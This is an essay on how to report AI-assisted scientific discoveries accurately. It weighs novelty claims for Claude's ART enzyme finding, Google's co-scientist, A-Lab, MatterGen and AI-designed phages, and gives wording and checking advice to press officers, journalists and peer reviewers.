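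*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a team gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, a second reviewed it, and agents opened new tasks as they went. The agents recovered about 200,000 reverse transcriptase clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to read. ART came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeat "by eye", then counted the copies, compared them with known systems and searched the literature.

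The company's post gives 950 agents, 210 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 21 hours. The technical report gives 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours. The rounding is harmless, but calling sessions "agents" could mislead readers, because a session is one run of an agent and the 950 weren't necessarily all running at the same time.

The laboratory evidence shows that the array does something. Anthropic's scientists found that it produces separate short RNAs. In published data from a *Staphylococcus* phage, those RNAs made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection, which would be a lot for useless DNA to produce. But the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, let alone that it edits genes.

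News coverage varied in how closely it kept to what had been shown. Reuters' *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System* (2026) attributed the claim to Anthropic and used the modest verb "helped". A news summary that the Society of Environmental Journalists reposted in *Anthropic AI Is Teaching Itself Biology. Now It's Made Its First Discovery* (2026) said the genes produce enzymes "that work in a new way", but nobody has shown that the enzymes work, or how.

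### Whether finding a pattern is a discovery

The biologist Lucas Harrington objected to Anthropic's claim in a widely shared post, which the head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what the system does. He wanted companies to set a high standard for claiming discoveries now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI finds a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

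The history of CRISPR partly supports him. Japanese researchers reported the odd DNA repeats in *E. coli* in 1987, experiments showed in 2007 that the repeats are part of an immune system, and researchers turned that system into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. If an announcement in 1987 had compared the repeats to a gene-editing technology, it would have been right by luck.

The research on TIGR-Tas, a more recent system, is an example of this further work. Feng Zhang's laboratory at MIT found more than 20,000 Tas proteins, mostly in viruses that infect bacteria, and their genes also had regularly spaced repeats nearby. The McGovern Institute, where Zhang works, reports that the team then showed that the repeats encode an RNA guide. The team had used a language model trained on proteins to sort the Tas proteins into families, so a press officer could have credited this discovery to AI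 too.

Harrington's objection is about the finding's importance and doesn't show that the array was already known. Noticing the CRISPR repeats was a real contribution even though nobody could explain them. MIT Technology Review also accepted that narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few is legitimate scientific work, and notable for a general-purpose chatbot. The objection would not have undermined the claim "Claude found an unexplained pattern beside a known enzyme", but "Claude discovers a novel enzyme system" leads readers to expect a known function.

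The word "autonomously" also needs qualifying. Anthropic's post says that its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report as describing two phases: a search that ran without people, and a later analysis in which "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The account closest to the report is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that Claude had found the system autonomously "mostly, though not entirely".

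### What another team already knew

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that he and his colleagues had studied the same enzymes for four years. They had nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and had known about the repeats for more than a year, but hadn't published. He was well placed to have seen them, because he, Gao and colleagues had already surveyed a large family of bacterial reverse transcriptases in *UG/Abi*. Zhang, a co-author of that survey, is also the outside expert whom Anthropic quotes as calling the ART work "genuinely intriguing".

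Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, made a similar point to the same newspaper, saying that "many of us know about these systems". It isn't clear whether he meant only the enzymes or the array as well.

Mestre's team had used Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished information with it. He wondered whether Anthropic had used those conversations to train later models. Anthropic replied that Claude was "not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The company also said it knew of no published work describing ART. Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway.

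He later narrowed the suspicion. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that he told CNN the two results were "essentially the same finding", but that he wasn't accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and couldn't show that it had. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic posted its paper on the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October. Five days later, Recul noted that no outsider could yet compare it with Mestre's drafts.

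There are at least four ways for two teams to have arrived at the same pattern:

- The model learned about it from Mestre's chats, which Anthropic denies.
- Anthropic's staff read his chats, which it also denies.
- People at Anthropic already knew that these enzymes were worth a look, and the brief reflected this. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists.
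- Claude found it independently, because the repeats are in public data and anyone who reads the right stretch of DNA can see them.

The last explanation is the simplest. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude recognising the repeats while reading the sequence, and they attribute this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence about how Claude noticed the repeats, but weaker evidence about why an agent was reading that stretch. Publishing the full brief and the complete transcripts would let outsiders judge how much guidance the agents had, and dated drafts from Copenhagen would show how closely the findings match.

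If Mestre's account is accurate, the headline claim that humans "had missed" the pattern is wrong, but Anthropic's claim that nobody had published the array could still be true. A literature search can check only the claim about publication, because researchers may notice something without publishing it. Scientists usually give priority to whoever publishes first, so ART may count as a new result even if another team had already seen it.

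### The hypothesis that took two days

A similar suspicion had arisen in February 2025, when Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a group of Gemini-based agents that propose and rank hypotheses. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested it on a question his team had already answered in unpublished experiments. The system's top-ranked hypothesis matched the team's answer. He told the BBC that he had emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

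The question was about stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which move between bacteria by using phages. A phage has a protein shell, the capsid, that carries its DNA, and a tail that attaches to particular bacteria. A cf-PICI makes its own capsid but no tail. Closely related cf-PICIs turn up in different species of bacteria, which is puzzling because most phages infect only a narrow range of hosts. The team's experiments showed that the tailless capsids leave the cell and pick up tails from different phages, including phages that infect other species. The tail determines which bacteria the DNA can enter.

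The BBC's headline, "AI cracks superbug problem in two days that took scientists years", compares unequal tasks, because the scientists spent much of that time on experiments and the system only had to suggest an answer. The problem was also about how one kind of DNA spreads, which matters for the evolution of dangerous bacteria, but answering it doesn't solve antibiotic resistance.

In March, New Scientist reported that the system's input included a 2023 paper by Penadés's group, whose title says that this family of elements "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, the researchers thought that an element could take tails only from phages in the same cell. The remaining step was to drop that restriction. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés told the magazine, and the system had put the bits together.

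That step still had some value, because the specialists had taken a long time to make it. The test was also better than most. The answer was unpublished, so the system couldn't have looked it up, and the experiments were finished, so nobody could adjust the answer to suit the hypothesis. But success on a single question is little evidence of how often the system is right. When the work appeared in *Cell* later in 2025, the title of the paper about the AI fairly said that it "mirrors experimental science".

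Google also used the co-scientist to propose drugs for liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. An outside scientist told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. A reader could have checked this by searching for each drug's name with "liver fibrosis".

### How an old crystal can look new

In materials science, the most common difficulty is identifying the material an experiment produced. The atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern. In an ordered crystal, each site in the pattern always holds the same element, while in a disordered crystal, two or more elements share the same kind of site at random. The same elements in the same proportions can therefore be described as either an ordered or a disordered crystal, and a database search for the ordered version may miss a disordered version that chemists have known for decades.

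Chemists usually identify a powder by X-ray diffraction. The crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distances over which the pattern repeats:

λ = 2*d* sin θ

where λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, *d* is the spacing between layers of atoms and θ is the angle. A longer repeat produces an extra peak at a smaller angle.

Take a single row of metal atoms, A and B, a distance *a* apart. If they alternate, ABAB, the pattern repeats every 2*a*. If they are mixed at random, every site is the same on average and the average pattern repeats every *a*. Only the ordered row has the extra peak. Its strength compared with the main peak is roughly

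(*f*_A − *f*_B)² / (*f*_A + *f*_B)²

where *f* is how strongly an atom scatters X-rays, which is approximately its number of electrons. For tantalum (73 electrons) and chromium (24), the ratio is (49/97)², or about 26%. A chemist would see such a peak easily, so its absence would be good evidence of disorder. For manganese (25) and iron (26), it is (1/51)², or 0.04%, and the two arrangements are almost impossible to tell apart this way.

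Software that predicts new crystals tends to propose ordered ones, because it is much easier to calculate the energy of a pattern with a definite element on every site. These calculations usually also assume a temperature of absolute zero. In a furnace, random mixing has an advantage. When two elements share sites equally, it lowers the free energy by up to

*kT* ln 2

per site, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At 1,000°C that is about 0.076 electronvolts. If the ordered arrangement is favoured by less than this, and nothing else intervenes, the atoms will tend to mix. The prediction may be correct at absolute zero while the laboratory makes the familiar disordered compound.

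### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the University of California, Berkeley, reported in *Nature* that their robotic A-Lab had attempted 58 novel compounds in 17 days and made 41 of them, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from calculations by Google DeepMind and the Materials Project, a public database. Models trained on published recipes suggested ingredients and temperatures, robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If too little of the target had formed, the system tried another recipe.

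Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and several colleagues examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their 2024 paper in *PRX Energy* covers 43 products, two more than the headline figure. About two-thirds of the products were probably known disordered versions of the ordered compounds that the A-Lab researchers had set out to make.

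They also found fault with the automated fitting. The standard technique, Rietveld refinement, calculates the pattern that a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. It always returns a best fit, even when the proposed structure is wrong. If nobody includes the disordered structure among the candidates, the software can report the ordered one with some confidence. A person would be more likely to notice a missing peak.

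Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied publicly that a human could do a higher-quality refinement of these samples, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. That defence is partly right, because the robots did choose recipes and make powders with little help. But the lab used its own analysis to decide whether each attempt had succeeded, so an error in that analysis affects the success rate as well as the claim of novelty. The paper's title also refers to "novel materials", although known materials would have demonstrated the automation equally well.

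### MatterGen's test compound

MatterGen, a Microsoft model described in *Nature* in January 2025, generates crystals much as image generators make pictures. It starts with a random arrangement of atoms and corrects it in many small steps. Microsoft trained it on about 600,000 calculated structures. Users can also ask for a property, such as a particular bulk modulus (a measure of how strongly a material resists compression).

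The team asked for 200 gigapascals. Collaborators in Shenzhen made one of the proposed materials, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆, and measured 169 gigapascals, about 16% below the target. That is a respectable result for a single attempt, since many proposed crystals can't be made at all.

In a 2025 preprint, the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt argued that the compound wasn't new. By his analysis, it was the same as a disordered tantalum chromium oxide reported in 1972, which was in MatterGen's training data. If he is right, this was a form of leakage, and the measurement is weak evidence that the model can design an unfamiliar material.

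The MatterGen team had disclosed part of the problem in Microsoft's announcement, which said that the tantalum and chromium atoms in the sample were disordered, unlike those in the proposed structure. The paper also introduced a way of comparing crystals that allows for disorder, so that a reshuffled version of a known material would not count as new. This method can work only if the known material is in the comparison set and the sample has been identified correctly. Juelsholt's objection concerns only this compound and doesn't show that the model's other proposals are copies.

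For either kind of material, a reader can ask the researchers whether they searched for disordered versions of the compound and whether a crystallographer outside the team has looked at the pattern. The Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, which collects structures from published experiments, includes disordered materials. A database that contains only calculated structures is much less useful for this search.

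### When a near match counts as new

Exact matches are the easy case. For drug-like molecules, chemists often describe each molecule by a list of structural features and calculate the Tanimoto similarity:

similarity = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of features in the two molecules and *c* is the number they share. If one has 40, the other has 50 and they share 30, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Identical lists score 1. No cut-off marks where novelty begins, so a claim that a molecule is "unlike any known drug" should come with the score and the name of its nearest neighbour.

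The antibiotic halicin shows why a new use must be distinguished from a new compound. In 2020, researchers at MIT trained a neural network on 2,335 molecules to predict which ones stop bacteria from growing, then applied it to a library of about 6,000 existing compounds. The library included halicin because other scientists had already studied it as a possible diabetes treatment. Its value as an antibiotic was new, and it cleared infections in mice. It is therefore defensible to write that AI discovered an antibiotic, but it would be false to write that AI designed one.

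Genomes allow finer comparisons. Asimov Press' *AI-Designed Phages* describes how researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used language models trained on DNA to write the genomes of 16 working phages. The researchers modelled the phages on ΦX174, a well-studied virus, and some infected *E. coli* as well as the original or better. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, the blogger eukaryote (2026) argues that the phages were not really novel. Eukaryote compares the work to training a chatbot on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then asking it for a poem about an albatross that opens with the same lines.

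The comparison is a good reason to ask what the model was trained on, but it goes too far if it suggests that the model simply copied. The most distinctive phage matched its nearest natural relative at about 93% of its DNA letters, and virologists often treat anything below 95% as a separate species. A random change can easily kill a virus with such a compact genome, so making a working virus with hundreds of changes is an achievement. Both sides would accept "new variants of a well-known virus" as a description.

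### A ladder of claims

A laboratory result can stop at any of five stages, and headlines often describe a later one than the evidence has reached.

1. **Candidate.** A search or a model has picked something out as worth a look.
2. **Prediction.** Someone has stated what it should be or do, specifically enough to be wrong.
3. **Made.** The object exists in a laboratory. For a natural system, researchers have grown it or observed it in cells.
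4. **Confirmed.** Measurements show that it is what the researchers said it was and does what they predicted.
5. **Shown useful.** It does a job that matters, ideally better than what people use already.

Novelty needs a separate column, because a known compound can reach the top and a new one can stay at the bottom.

| Case | Stage reached | What is missing | What was already known |
|---|---|---|---|
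| ART | Prediction, with signs of activity in cells | Evidence that the enzyme is active, and its function | The enzyme; the array too, according to Mestre's unpublished work |
| AI co-scientist | Prediction by the system, confirmed by people's earlier experiments | A success rate over many questions | That the elements steal phage tails |
| A-Lab | Made | Correct identification of the products | About two-thirds of the compounds, in disordered form |
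| MatterGen's oxide | Made, with one property measured | Agreement that it is a new compound | The same material, reported in 1972, according to Juelsholt |
| AI-written phages | Confirmed as working viruses | A demonstrated medical use | ΦX174 and its relatives |
| Halicin | Shown useful in mice | Evidence in patients | The molecule, but not its use as an antibiotic |

ART is near the bottom because the work is so recent. Experiments could move it up within months, but they would not change who first saw the repeats. If the short RNAs turn out to guide the enzyme, the comparison with CRISPR will have been a good guess. The experiments could also show that the array has some ordinary role in the life of the phage.

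## Writing the headline, the article or the review

The checks cover four claims: that the method is AI, that the method is new, that the result is new, and that the AI did the work. Usually some hold up, some fail, and one or two remain unresolved. The headline should contain only claims that held up. In the article, the writer can attribute an unresolved claim to whoever made it. If a quotation contains a claim that failed, the next sentence should correct it.

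### Replacements for "AI"

Several organisations now tell writers to name the type of system. Aspen Digital (2026), part of a US think tank, drew up criteria for good AI reporting with the Online News Association. One of its examples replaces "Human Resources AI for job interviews" with "an emotion recognition system that scores interview recordings". The Associated Press (AP) stylebook, which many newsrooms follow, added an entry on "AI agent" in its May 2026 edition. The entry advises writers to explain the specific use, according to *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026). *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026), an article in a European cardiology journal, accepts that it is too late to change everyday usage but argues for more specific terms in science and medicine.

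| What the methods section describes | Write | Add if there is room |
|---|---|---|
| Solving known equations step by step | Simulation | What it simulates |
| Adjusting settings to improve a score | Optimisation program | What it adjusted, and who chose the score |
| Altering and selecting candidates | Evolutionary search | Which designs it could choose from |
| Fitting a few coefficients | Statistical model | The source of the data |
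| Training a network on measurements or simulations | Neural network, or machine-learning model | The training data |
| A model trained on text | Language model | Its name, and "the kind behind chatbots" |
| A language model using tools over many steps | AI agent | The task, and who set it |

The term "AI" is least misleading in the last two rows. PMJA's *AI Vocabulary Guide* (2026), written for US public-media newsrooms, explains that most people who say "AI" now mean software that generates text, images or sound. An optimisation program is very different from that. Euphemisms such as "weighted networks" can also mislead.

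Sometimes it is best to delete a claim about AI rather than reword it. Cutts (2026), in *AI is Changing Science*, advises science reporters to learn to tell when the use of AI is noteworthy, now that researchers use it for everything from data analysis to running whole studies. If a neural network removed the noise from a telescope image of a star, the news is probably what the image shows about the star.

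Much of the current guidance is about verbs. In September 2026, AP warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand", according to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* (2026). Aspen Digital prefers "generates" to "writes", and "researchers developed the AI system to …" to "the AI did this". The largest experiment on human-like verbs found that they barely changed readers' opinions, so a writer short of space should first explain what people did. Making people the subject of every sentence can also mislead. "Researchers used Claude to speed up an algorithm" would hide that Claude found the new 3SUM algorithm.

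### Three headlines rewritten

Space.com's headline about Urania, the program that searched for detector layouts, was "AI designs 50 gravitational wave detectors that could outperform human-made ones". A more accurate version is only slightly longer:

> Optimisation program finds 50 gravitational-wave detector designs that beat planned one in simulations

- "AI" becomes "optimisation program" because Urania learned nothing from data.
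- "Designs" becomes "finds" because the program searched inside a template that physicists had built.
- "Detectors" becomes "detector designs" because nobody has built one.
- "Could outperform" becomes "beat … in simulations". The designs did win, and the reader can now see where.
- "Human-made ones" becomes "planned one" because the comparison was with a single detector, Voyager, which doesn't exist yet either.

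For an old result presented as new, take the OpenAI executive's post about GPT-5 and put it in headline form: "GPT-5 finds solutions to 10 previously unsolved Erdős problems". It should have been:

> GPT-5 finds published solutions to ten maths problems that a website listed as open

The story is smaller with the corrected headline, but still worth reporting. Adding "published" makes clear that "finds solutions" means finding existing solutions, not working out new ones. "Previously unsolved" becomes "that a website listed as open" because the listing didn't show that the problems were unsolved. "Erdős" becomes "maths" for general readers, though a specialist publication should keep it. "GPT-5" and "finds" can stay.

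The third headline is invented, and has the opposite fault. An editor who is tired of hype might have introduced the 3SUM result with "AI firm's tool makes tiny improvement to textbook algorithm". The result deserves this instead:

> Claude discovers algorithm that overturns two long-held assumptions in computer science

- "AI firm's tool" becomes "Claude" because the model found the algorithm. The first paragraph should explain that Claude is a language model and that two computer scientists simplified and strengthened its work.
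- "Makes" becomes "discovers" because nobody had such an algorithm before.
- "Tiny improvement" becomes "overturns two long-held assumptions" because the result matters for that and not for its speed.
- "Textbook algorithm" goes because the new algorithm isn't an adjustment to the textbook one.

The new headline also avoids "breakthrough", which would add praise without information, and makes no promise of faster computers.

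### For press officers

A writer can ask the researchers what they would call the method when talking to a specialist, what the closest earlier work is, and what they compared each number with. Asking for the closest earlier work is better than asking "Is it new?" because the researchers have to name a specific work to answer.

Reporters should speak to the person who wrote or ran the program as well as the senior author. If an outside laboratory or company supplied part of the work, they should also ask that group whether the press release divides the credit fairly.

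**What to write.** Put the method, the comparison and the main limit in the first paragraph. The release about THOR, the "AI" that solved a "100-year-old physics problem", could have opened like this:

> Physicists have found a faster way to calculate some properties of crystals. Their method, a tensor-train approximation, took about 5 core hours to map how tin's structure changes under pressure, compared with 2,560 for a standard simulation. So far it works only for crystals made of one kind of atom.

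**When to hold a release.** A release should wait until outsiders can read a paper or technical report. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that announcements without one endanger proper evaluation. The release should also wait if the researchers can't agree on what to call the method or if nobody has searched earlier publications for the result.

A press officer who has half an hour can ask one researcher the three questions and search the paper for every word in the draft headline. If there are several days, the press officer can ask a specialist from another department to read the draft and mark any claim that goes beyond the paper.

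### Whether careful wording costs coverage

Press officers may fear that a modest release will get less attention. The best evidence on this comes from a Cardiff University group that studies health news.

*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) combined data on 996 press releases from universities and journals. Among releases about correlations, 63% of those with a caveat about cause and effect got into the news, compared with 47% of those without. When a release had a caveat, 46% of news stories included one, and 10% did when the release had none. But these findings are themselves correlations, and careful press officers may have had more newsworthy research to promote.

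A paper that traced exaggerated news back to press releases got a lot of attention when it came out in December 2014. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020), from the same group, compared press releases from the six months after that paper with releases from the same months a year earlier. The share that presented a paper's correlation as a cause fell from 28% to 13%.

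This evidence is weaker than it looks. Only 98 releases qualified, so the true figure could plausibly have been from 16% to 45% in 2014 and from 6% to 25% in 2015. The researchers had no comparison group of press offices that hadn't heard of the paper. A similar analysis of releases from 2011 had found 19%, so 2014 may just have been a bad year. The researchers point out most of these limits. They were also measuring the influence of their own group's work.

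Overstatement in the news fell from 30% to 20%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Bratton and colleagues show why even a real effect would be hard to detect. About 70% of news stories overstate the finding when the press release does, and about 15% do when it doesn't. So if the share of press releases that overstate falls from 28% to 13%, the share of news stories that overstate should fall only from about 30% to 22%.

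Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial, which avoids the problem of a bad year. Nine UK press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication, and the researchers randomly assigned each to one of four groups:

- a suggestion to match the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by writing "may increase" about a correlation
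- a suggestion to add a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect
- both suggestions
- a control group, with an irrelevant change such as "drink" for "beverage".

The press offices could reject any suggestion. The table compares the releases first by random group and then by their final wording.

| Outcome | With the suggestion | Without it | Careful final wording | Other final wording |
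|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim in the news matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| News mentioned whether the study could show a cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | Under 1% |
| Release with matched claims got coverage | 55% | 55% | 58–60% | 58–60% |
| Release with a sentence on causality got coverage | 53% | 56% | 66% | 52% |

Only the first row shows a significant difference between the randomly assigned groups, and it came mostly from releases that got both suggestions. The groups differed little because many press offices were already writing carefully. Among releases about correlations, 91% had a suitably cautious main claim with the suggestion and 82% without it. Comparing releases by their final wording shows much larger differences, but the wording wasn't randomly assigned, so other differences between the releases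 may explain part of the gap.

The same problem makes the 55% in both groups less reassuring, since those releases were worded almost alike. The sentence on causality is a better test, because 40% of releases contained one in the groups that got the suggestion, compared with 17% in the others. The difference in coverage, 53% against 56%, was not significant. The trial therefore detected no loss of coverage from accurate wording, but it can't rule out a loss of up to about six percentage points.

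All three studies tested wording about health findings. No one seems to have run a trial of replacing "AI" with "optimisation program", which could reduce coverage if editors are looking for AI stories. A press officer worried about this can keep "AI" in the headline if the first sentence names the method.

### For journalists

Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, illustrate each pitfall with a published news story. These seven matter most for labels and novelty:

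| Pitfall | Their example | What to do with a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Misreporting a study | An article cited a study as evidence for machine learning in teaching, but the study never mentions machine learning | Search the paper for the label |
| False claims about a tool | A grading program "teaches itself how to score", when it compared answers with a key that people had supplied | Ask what people wrote by hand |
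| Reusing publicity terms | "Read students' handwriting", a phrase from the company's website | Describe what goes in and what comes out |
| Downplaying human work | Online courses "freed teachers from lecturing", although someone had to record the lectures | Name the people and their tasks |
| Treating the developers as neutral | An article on university exams written almost entirely from the seller's perspective | Call someone with no stake in it |
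| Hyperbole | A "machine-learning revolution" had brought "real progress" in education, with no evidence given | Ask for the comparison with older methods |
| Numbers without conditions | An algorithm predicts crime with "90% accuracy", with no explanation of what that means | Give the task and the baseline |

Seven of the 18 examples come from one 2019 *New York Times* article, so the list shows what the mistakes look like but not how common they are. Some of the list is also out of date. The first pitfall is describing AI systems as acting without human supervision. That was nearly always wrong in 2022, but AI agents now work unattended for hours, so a reporter has to find out which parts of the work they did alone.

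Besides the questions for press officers, it helps to ask what would have happened without the AI, how many attempts failed, and who chose the problem.

**Whom to call.** The Open Notebook's *Sample Annotation* (2023), a guide for science writers, recommends asking outside AI researchers whether the results are as novel as claimed. It also describes how the reporter Karen Hao calls experts in the field who don't use AI. For a new material, that could be a crystallographer, and for a proof, someone who has worked on the problem. Rivals are worth calling too, as the dispute over Claude's enzyme system showed.

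A reporter with half an hour can do the checks in the left-hand column of this table, and should write a narrower story than a reporter with several days.

| Check | Half an hour | Several days |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Compare the headline claim in the paper and the release (5 minutes) | Ask who added each stronger word, and why |
| Method | Look in the methods section for training data and a score (10 minutes) | Have a specialist in the method read the paper |
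| Comparison | Find out what the main number was compared with (5 minutes) | Ask for the older method's speed at equal accuracy |
| Novelty | Search for a description of the result, without its name (5 minutes) | Call two people who work on the same problem, including a rival |
| Text | Name the method, and attribute what is unresolved (5 minutes) | Put the criticisms to the researchers and include their reply |

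A five-minute search can show that a result is old but can't establish that it is new. An article written on a short deadline should therefore avoid "first" and "never before" unless a specialist has already publicly confirmed the claim, and should instead say "the researchers found no earlier example". According to Meir in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, AP advises journalists to avoid quoting company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they say. Writers who don't have time to check a quotation should leave it out.

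**When to hold.** Writers should hold a story if outsiders have nothing to examine, or if an expert has named an earlier paper and the researchers haven't responded. They should also hold it if novelty is the only news and nobody independent has looked at that claim. They don't need to wait for a journal when a proof checker has verified a proof or anyone can check a counterexample with algebra.

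### For peer reviewers

Reviewers see a claim before it reaches a press office, and they can ask for changes to the abstract that everyone else will copy. For machine learning, the most useful general tool is a checklist by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023), in *REFORMS*. Nineteen researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, which cover a study from its goals to its limits. Six questions based on it are especially relevant here:

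- Why did the study use machine learning at all?
- Which models did the researchers train, and why those?
- Did they compare them with appropriate baselines?
- Could information from the test data have reached the model through data preparation, duplicates or an illegitimate input?
- How uncertain are the scores?
- Where do the researchers not expect the findings to hold?

The first and third questions could have prompted an earlier comparison between the aftershock network and a two-parameter formula.

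REFORMS is for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. It excludes simulations, and Kapoor and colleagues expect it to be less useful for searches through huge spaces, such as possible new materials, or when a laboratory can easily verify the result. REFORMS would therefore not suit Urania. If a paper describes its method as AI but most of the checklist doesn't apply, the reviewer should ask what "AI" refers to. None of the 32 items covers whether a method or result is new, so reviewers have to add that question themselves.

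**What to ask.** Reviewers can ask for the code and data with the manuscript. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request. In 1,669 cases, they did not. If language models helped with the research, reviewers can also ask which decisions the models made. *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (Trattner, 2026) points out that journals ask whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped, and proposes that researchers keep a short record of these decisions as they work.

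Reviewers usually can't discuss a confidential manuscript with outsiders, but they can ask the editor to find another referee, such as a specialist in the older method.

**What to write.** Comment separately on the label, the method and the result. ICTworks' *We Have an Artificial Intelligence Definition Problem in ICT4D*, about technology in international development, criticises a paper that called a digital ledger an AI tool. It wants researchers to justify such a label against a specific technical definition or choose another word. A reviewer could put it like this:

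> The abstract attributes these designs to AI, but the methods section describes numerical optimisation without training data. Please name the method in the abstract. Please also compare it with the closest earlier method at equal accuracy. The designs themselves appear to be new.

A paper needs revision before acceptance if its main conclusion depends on a missing baseline, possible leakage or an uncertain identification, but a bad label only needs rewording.

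In half an hour, a reviewer can compare the abstract with the methods section and go through the six questions. A reviewer with several days can also search the literature properly and perhaps test the code, but fully reproducing a paper can take much longer. The editors of one special issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce 12 papers and succeeded with seven.

### Calling a real advance hype

Kapoor and Narayanan's checklist of pitfalls includes unjustified claims about future progress. Their example is a 2021 article predicting that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". The article gave no evidence, so the criticism was fair, but OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the checklist came out. An unsupported claim may still be true, so a sceptical article needs more than a lack of evidence to call it false.

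Past failed claims are a good reason to check the next one, but they can't replace the check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only 30 of every 100 claimed solutions are new. Specialists search for earlier solutions, find nine out of ten of those that exist, and never mistake a new result for an old one. They will identify 63 of the 70 old results and miss seven. Of the 37 results that remain, 30 are new, or 81%. A writer who dismisses one of these because most such claims turn out to be false is using the 30% chance that applied before the search.

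Simplicity is also a poor reason to dismiss a method, as Urania's designs show, and other people can check a simple method more easily. The cardiology article describes language models as "statistical tools for predicting text", which is a fair summary of their basic training but doesn't help anyone decide whether a proof is correct.

A result's correctness and its importance also need separate sentences. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of Mathematics*, thinks the results that AI maths start-ups rush to announce are "mostly correct and also not very interesting", so a headline that called them fake would contradict him.

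Sceptical claims can be just as tempting to repeat as enthusiastic ones. In October 2026, the University of California, Berkeley, announced in a press release that ten minutes of AI use "erodes your ability to persist at hard things". Cutts (2026) admits in *Are scientists to blame for sensationalist science news?* to being delighted by the claim because it was exactly what Cutts wanted to believe. The biologist Carl Bergstrom had criticised the release the day before.

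Some signs that a sceptical story has skipped the checks:

- **It doesn't identify the result.** Gebru and Bender wrote that the summer's mathematical results were less new than they seemed. Readers can test that only one result at a time.
- **It uses "just" instead of a citation.** "Just a recombination of known ideas" should come with the earlier work, and an explanation of why nobody had combined the ideas before.
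- **It borrows evidence from a different kind of system.** A chatbot's invented references don't count against an optimiser, and an optimiser's narrowness doesn't count against a language model.
- **Its evidence is out of date.** GPT-5's ten problems in 2025 can't settle what a model proved in 2026.
- **It treats a dispute over credit as a dispute over truth.** A company can treat a rival badly and still have a correct proof.
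- **It quotes only critics.** They can have competing products, unpublished work or a reputation at stake, just as developers can.

A sceptical article can still credit what is new. An article about the repeats that Claude found in viral DNA could read: "Claude found an unexplained pattern beside a known enzyme. Nobody has shown what it does, and a team in Copenhagen says it had already seen the pattern but hadn't published it."
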